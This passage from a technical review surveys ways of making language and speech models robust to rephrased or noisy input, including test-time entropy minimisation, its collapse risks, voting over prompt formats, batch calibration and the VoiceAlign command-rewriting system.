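Two more elaborate methods rarely did better. One penalises a model for giving different answer probabilities to two phrasings, and the other trains it to represent equivalent prompts similarly. Both generally achieved their immediate aims on familiar tasks, but the effect mostly disappeared on new ones. Hu and colleagues got similarly disappointing results when they tried to train Llama to handle speech-like questions.

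Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute part of the difficulty to conflicts between differently phrased templates. Training adjusts each of a model's weights up or down, and for 57% to 64% of the weights, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions. If four templates would change a weight by +3, +2, +1 and −4, the average change is only +0.5. Using one template per training step avoids this cancellation within a step, and it gave the most reliable gains on the worst templates.

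*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a thesis on the same problem, resolves the conflict by averaging only the changes that agree with the majority direction, which gives +2 in the example. This method nearly halved the variation on individual questions in models whose weights were all trained, with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation. The largest models tested have 8 billion parameters, and none of the templates contains typos or casual speech.

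### How a model can adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation changes a model's weights after an input arrives, without knowing the correct answer. The usual method makes the model more certain of its own predictions by lowering their entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely and zero when one has a probability of 100%.

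Suppose a recogniser gives "thirty" a 60% chance and "thirteen" 40%. The entropy is 0.673. Let z be the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words, which is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.097, so raising z lowers the entropy. A step of size 1 raises z to 0.503. "Thirty" now has a 62% chance, and the entropy is 0.663. If the speaker said "thirteen", the step has made the recogniser slightly more confident in the wrong word.

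This can still help on average because the update changes weights used to transcribe the whole recording. Clear words can adapt the recogniser to a speaker's voice or a noisy room, and it may then transcribe the unclear words correctly.

SUTA, a method Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives clear sounds more influence by dividing the raw scores by 2.5 before computing the entropy. In a two-word choice, a 99% prediction would normally affect the scores about half as strongly as a 60% one. After the division, it affects them about five times as strongly as the 60% one. On noisy recordings, SUTA lowered the word error rate from 31.2% to 25.0% with the division, but only to 29.9% without it.

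### Collapse

Entropy is also zero if a model gives the same answer to every input with complete certainty. *CAMA* (2026) describes how this happens in models that classify images. Corrupted images look more alike to the model, which biases it towards particular answers. Minimising entropy amplifies this bias until the model gives every image the same label, such as "cat". According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), the risk is greater with weaker models because their wrong guesses produce unreliable updates.

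SUTA limits the damage by making only ten updates and restoring the original weights after each recording. It also minimises a second term, which for each moment of sound equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That term is also zero under complete certainty, so it can't rule out collapse by itself. Clips under 2 seconds are the most at risk because they contain few different sounds. They still improved by about 12% in relative terms, compared with 17.5% for longer clips.

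### Results for recognisers

Whisper and many other recent recognisers predict each token partly from the tokens before it, so the entropy of a whole transcript matters. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, show that the correct direction for the update has two parts:

∇H = E[Ĥ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

Here y is a transcript sampled from the model, π(y) is its probability, Ĥ(y) is the sum of the entropies at its tokens, and E is an average over samples. In gradient descent, the first part makes uncertain transcripts less likely, and the second makes the model more certain at each token. Earlier methods for such recognisers often used only the second part, with a single transcript.

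The table shows word error rates in per cent before and after adaptation. The first five rows are for SUTA with wav2vec 2.0. The last three are averages for the best method Huang and colleagues tested, with a small version of Whisper.

| Recordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult audiobooks | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| The same with strong added noise | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| Noisy readings of newspaper text | 31.2 | 25.0 |
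| Common Voice | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| TED talks | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Audiobooks with ten kinds of noise | 22.5 | 19.2 |
| English with six foreign accents | 19.4 | 16.2 |
| Seven other European languages | 24.6 | 22.6 |

These are good tests on unfamiliar variation. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on noisy audiobooks and kept them for the other recordings, while Huang and colleagues chose theirs on Common Voice. SUTA even helped with audiobooks similar to its recogniser's training data, so there was no sign that it made recognition of ordinary speech worse.

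The simpler method with a single transcript was less dependable. It raised the error rate for Spanish-accented English from 18.3% to 19.5%, while the full method lowered it to 15.2%. Beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts before choosing one, lowered the rate to 17.0% without changing any weights. It also did better than adaptation on Polish recordings.

Adaptation also takes time and memory. SUTA needs about 0.12 seconds per second of speech on a graphics card. *SUTA-LM* (2025) reduces the work by choosing the number of updates for each clip. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that most methods for speech use too much memory to apply easily to very large models.

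Better transcription doesn't guarantee better answers. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted Phi-4-Multimodal, an audio-native model, to recordings with noise and echo. Its word error rate fell from 32.7% to 26.3%, but its accuracy on questions about recordings rose only from 33.0% to 33.8%. These are the best results from several settings, apparently selected using the test recordings, so even the small gain in accuracy may be overstated.

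These trials all vary noise, accent, language or the source of the recordings, and none isolates pauses, stuttering or self-corrections. If a recogniser confidently turns "be- be- become" into "be be become", making it more confident would not remove the extra words.

### Results for language models

Studies of text models disagree about whether lowering entropy helps. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that ten training steps on one unlabelled example improved models more than conventional reinforcement learning with thousands of examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains on mathematics and science questions across several model families. Some of the largest gains were in models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. Both studies used the method as extra training before use, not separately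 for each message.

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that minimising entropy could harm performance, and that lowering the model's perplexity on the user's input worked better. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) also warns that entropy can be a poor target for models that generate text, and that minimising it naively can make them overconfident or cause collapse.

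Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation by describing the method as reshaping a model's output without teaching it anything. If a model answers correctly in 60 samples out of 100, sharpening its preferences should raise that number, but if it usually gives the same wrong answer, sharpening makes that mistake more frequent. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the second case is common on hard questions.

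Lowering perplexity on the input seems more promising for unusual phrasing because it adapts the model to how the user writes. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* lists dialect and slang among the shifts its method is meant to handle. But lower perplexity may not lead to better answers, so a trial would need to score the model's answers to matched standard and dialect questions.

### Five methods for unstable formats

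*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five remedies for sensitivity to prompt format on eight open models and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The study varied capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples.

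| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of inputs | Smaller spread on 6 models, higher accuracy on all 8 |
| Template ensembles | Averages the answer probabilities over several formats | Smaller spread on 4 models, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers whose probability varies when random tokens change | Worst average ranking for correctness |
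| Adapter trained on varied formats | Adds a small set of weights trained on many formats | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread on only 1 model |
| Adapter with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different outputs for different formats | Larger spread and lower accuracy than the plain adapter |

Batch calibration assumes that a format can bias a model towards certain answers. Suppose a model sorts messages into complaints and enquiries, and its scores (log-probabilities) average −0.4 for "complaint" and −1.2 for "enquiry". A message with scores of −0.6 and −0.8 would count as a complaint. Subtracting the averages changes the scores to −0.2 and +0.4, so the message counts as an enquiry.

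That correction is wrong if most messages really are complaints. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, batch calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's, and its average ranking fell below the baseline's. Customers' messages are often this lopsided, so a company would need a good estimate of the true proportions before using the method.

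They also tested whether the adapter could handle unfamiliar formats. New combinations of familiar separators, capitals and spacing made little difference, but the adapter had hardly reduced the spread to begin with, so there was little reduction to lose. When they trained it on data from a different source, accuracy fell below the baseline. Its high accuracy had depended largely on seeing similar tasks in training.

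For multiple-choice questions, choosing the option with the highest probability was more stable than having the model write out its answer. On a poster about the study, Seleznyov and colleagues add that for longer mathematical answers, the better way of generating text depended on the model.

### Voting over several phrasings

Many commercial models don't give access to the probabilities that most of these methods need. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 each question in several formats and took the most common answer. On ten tasks, this cut GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.5 to 2.8. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model. A vote is less vulnerable than an average to one very bad format, but it multiplies the number of model calls.

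Voting also makes a model's most common answer even more common. If each of five phrasings independently gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If that rate is 40% and all the errors give the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Nor does voting correct a mistake in the user's message, such as a misheard number, because every format or paraphrase will repeat it.

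### Correct, rewrite or ask

Cleaning the input leaves the model unchanged, and any language model can do the cleaning. In the study of spoken questions about code, minimal correction, which fixes likely errors but keeps the user's wording, undid more than half of the harm from transcription errors. Apple's deletion of stray repetitions is a similar remedy for speech. Full rewriting is riskier, since in HIVE it lowered accuracy more than the casual speech it was meant to improve.

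Neither approach can supply a detail that the user left out. *VoiceAlign* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2026) combines rewriting with requests for missing information. The program sits between the user and Apple's Voice Control, which lets people edit text with spoken commands but requires exact phrasing. It transcribes the command, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to convert it to the required form, and plays the result to Voice Control in a synthetic voice.

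To guard against invented content, the instructions require Claude to take the details of a command from consecutive words the user said, with a few defined exceptions, and to correct a command only when its confidence is high. "Select the word Apple" becomes "select apple". "Insert the word Apple" doesn't specify where the word should go, so VoiceAlign shows the user how to complete the command.

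Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah had 12 people use VoiceAlign to correct 20 sentences each. Their commands failed 13.7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for 16 people who had used Voice Control alone in an earlier study. They also needed fewer commands per correction, an average of 3.7 compared with 4.9. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so some of the difference could come from the participants.

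The causes of failure suggest that much of the improvement did not come from rewriting. This table shows failures per 100 commands, calculated from the reported shares.

| Cause | Voice Control alone | With VoiceAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Pause too long | 8.9 | 0 |
| Wrong form of command | 9.6 | about 2.7 |
| Misheard words | 8.4 | 10.5 |

VoiceAlign allows pauses of 3 seconds instead of 1 to 2, and this change alone could account for the largest reduction. In Apple's work on stuttering, waiting longer also prevented many failures. Rewriting probably explains most of the fall in badly formed commands, but it did not reduce misheard words.

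VoiceAlign adds a delay because Claude could take 2 to 3 seconds to respond, and half of the participants noticed the wait. It also rejected a few valid commands, and some of its suggestions did not match what the user was trying to do.

To shorten the wait, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah trained a 270-million-parameter model that runs on the user's computer and responds in 0.2 seconds. It converted over 90% of test commands correctly, but Claude had generated both the training and the test commands from the same templates and error categories. The trial with people is better evidence about unfamiliar phrasing because the participants chose their own words, but they were all fluent English speakers without speech difficulties, and they did the same editing tasks that had guided the design.

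A much larger trial, SymptomAI, supports asking for missing information. Chatbots that interviewed users about their symptoms gave more accurate diagnoses, but the trial did not vary how people phrased their answers. None of these studies compared systems that correct, rewrite or ask about the same flawed requests, so they can't show when a question is worth the extra time.
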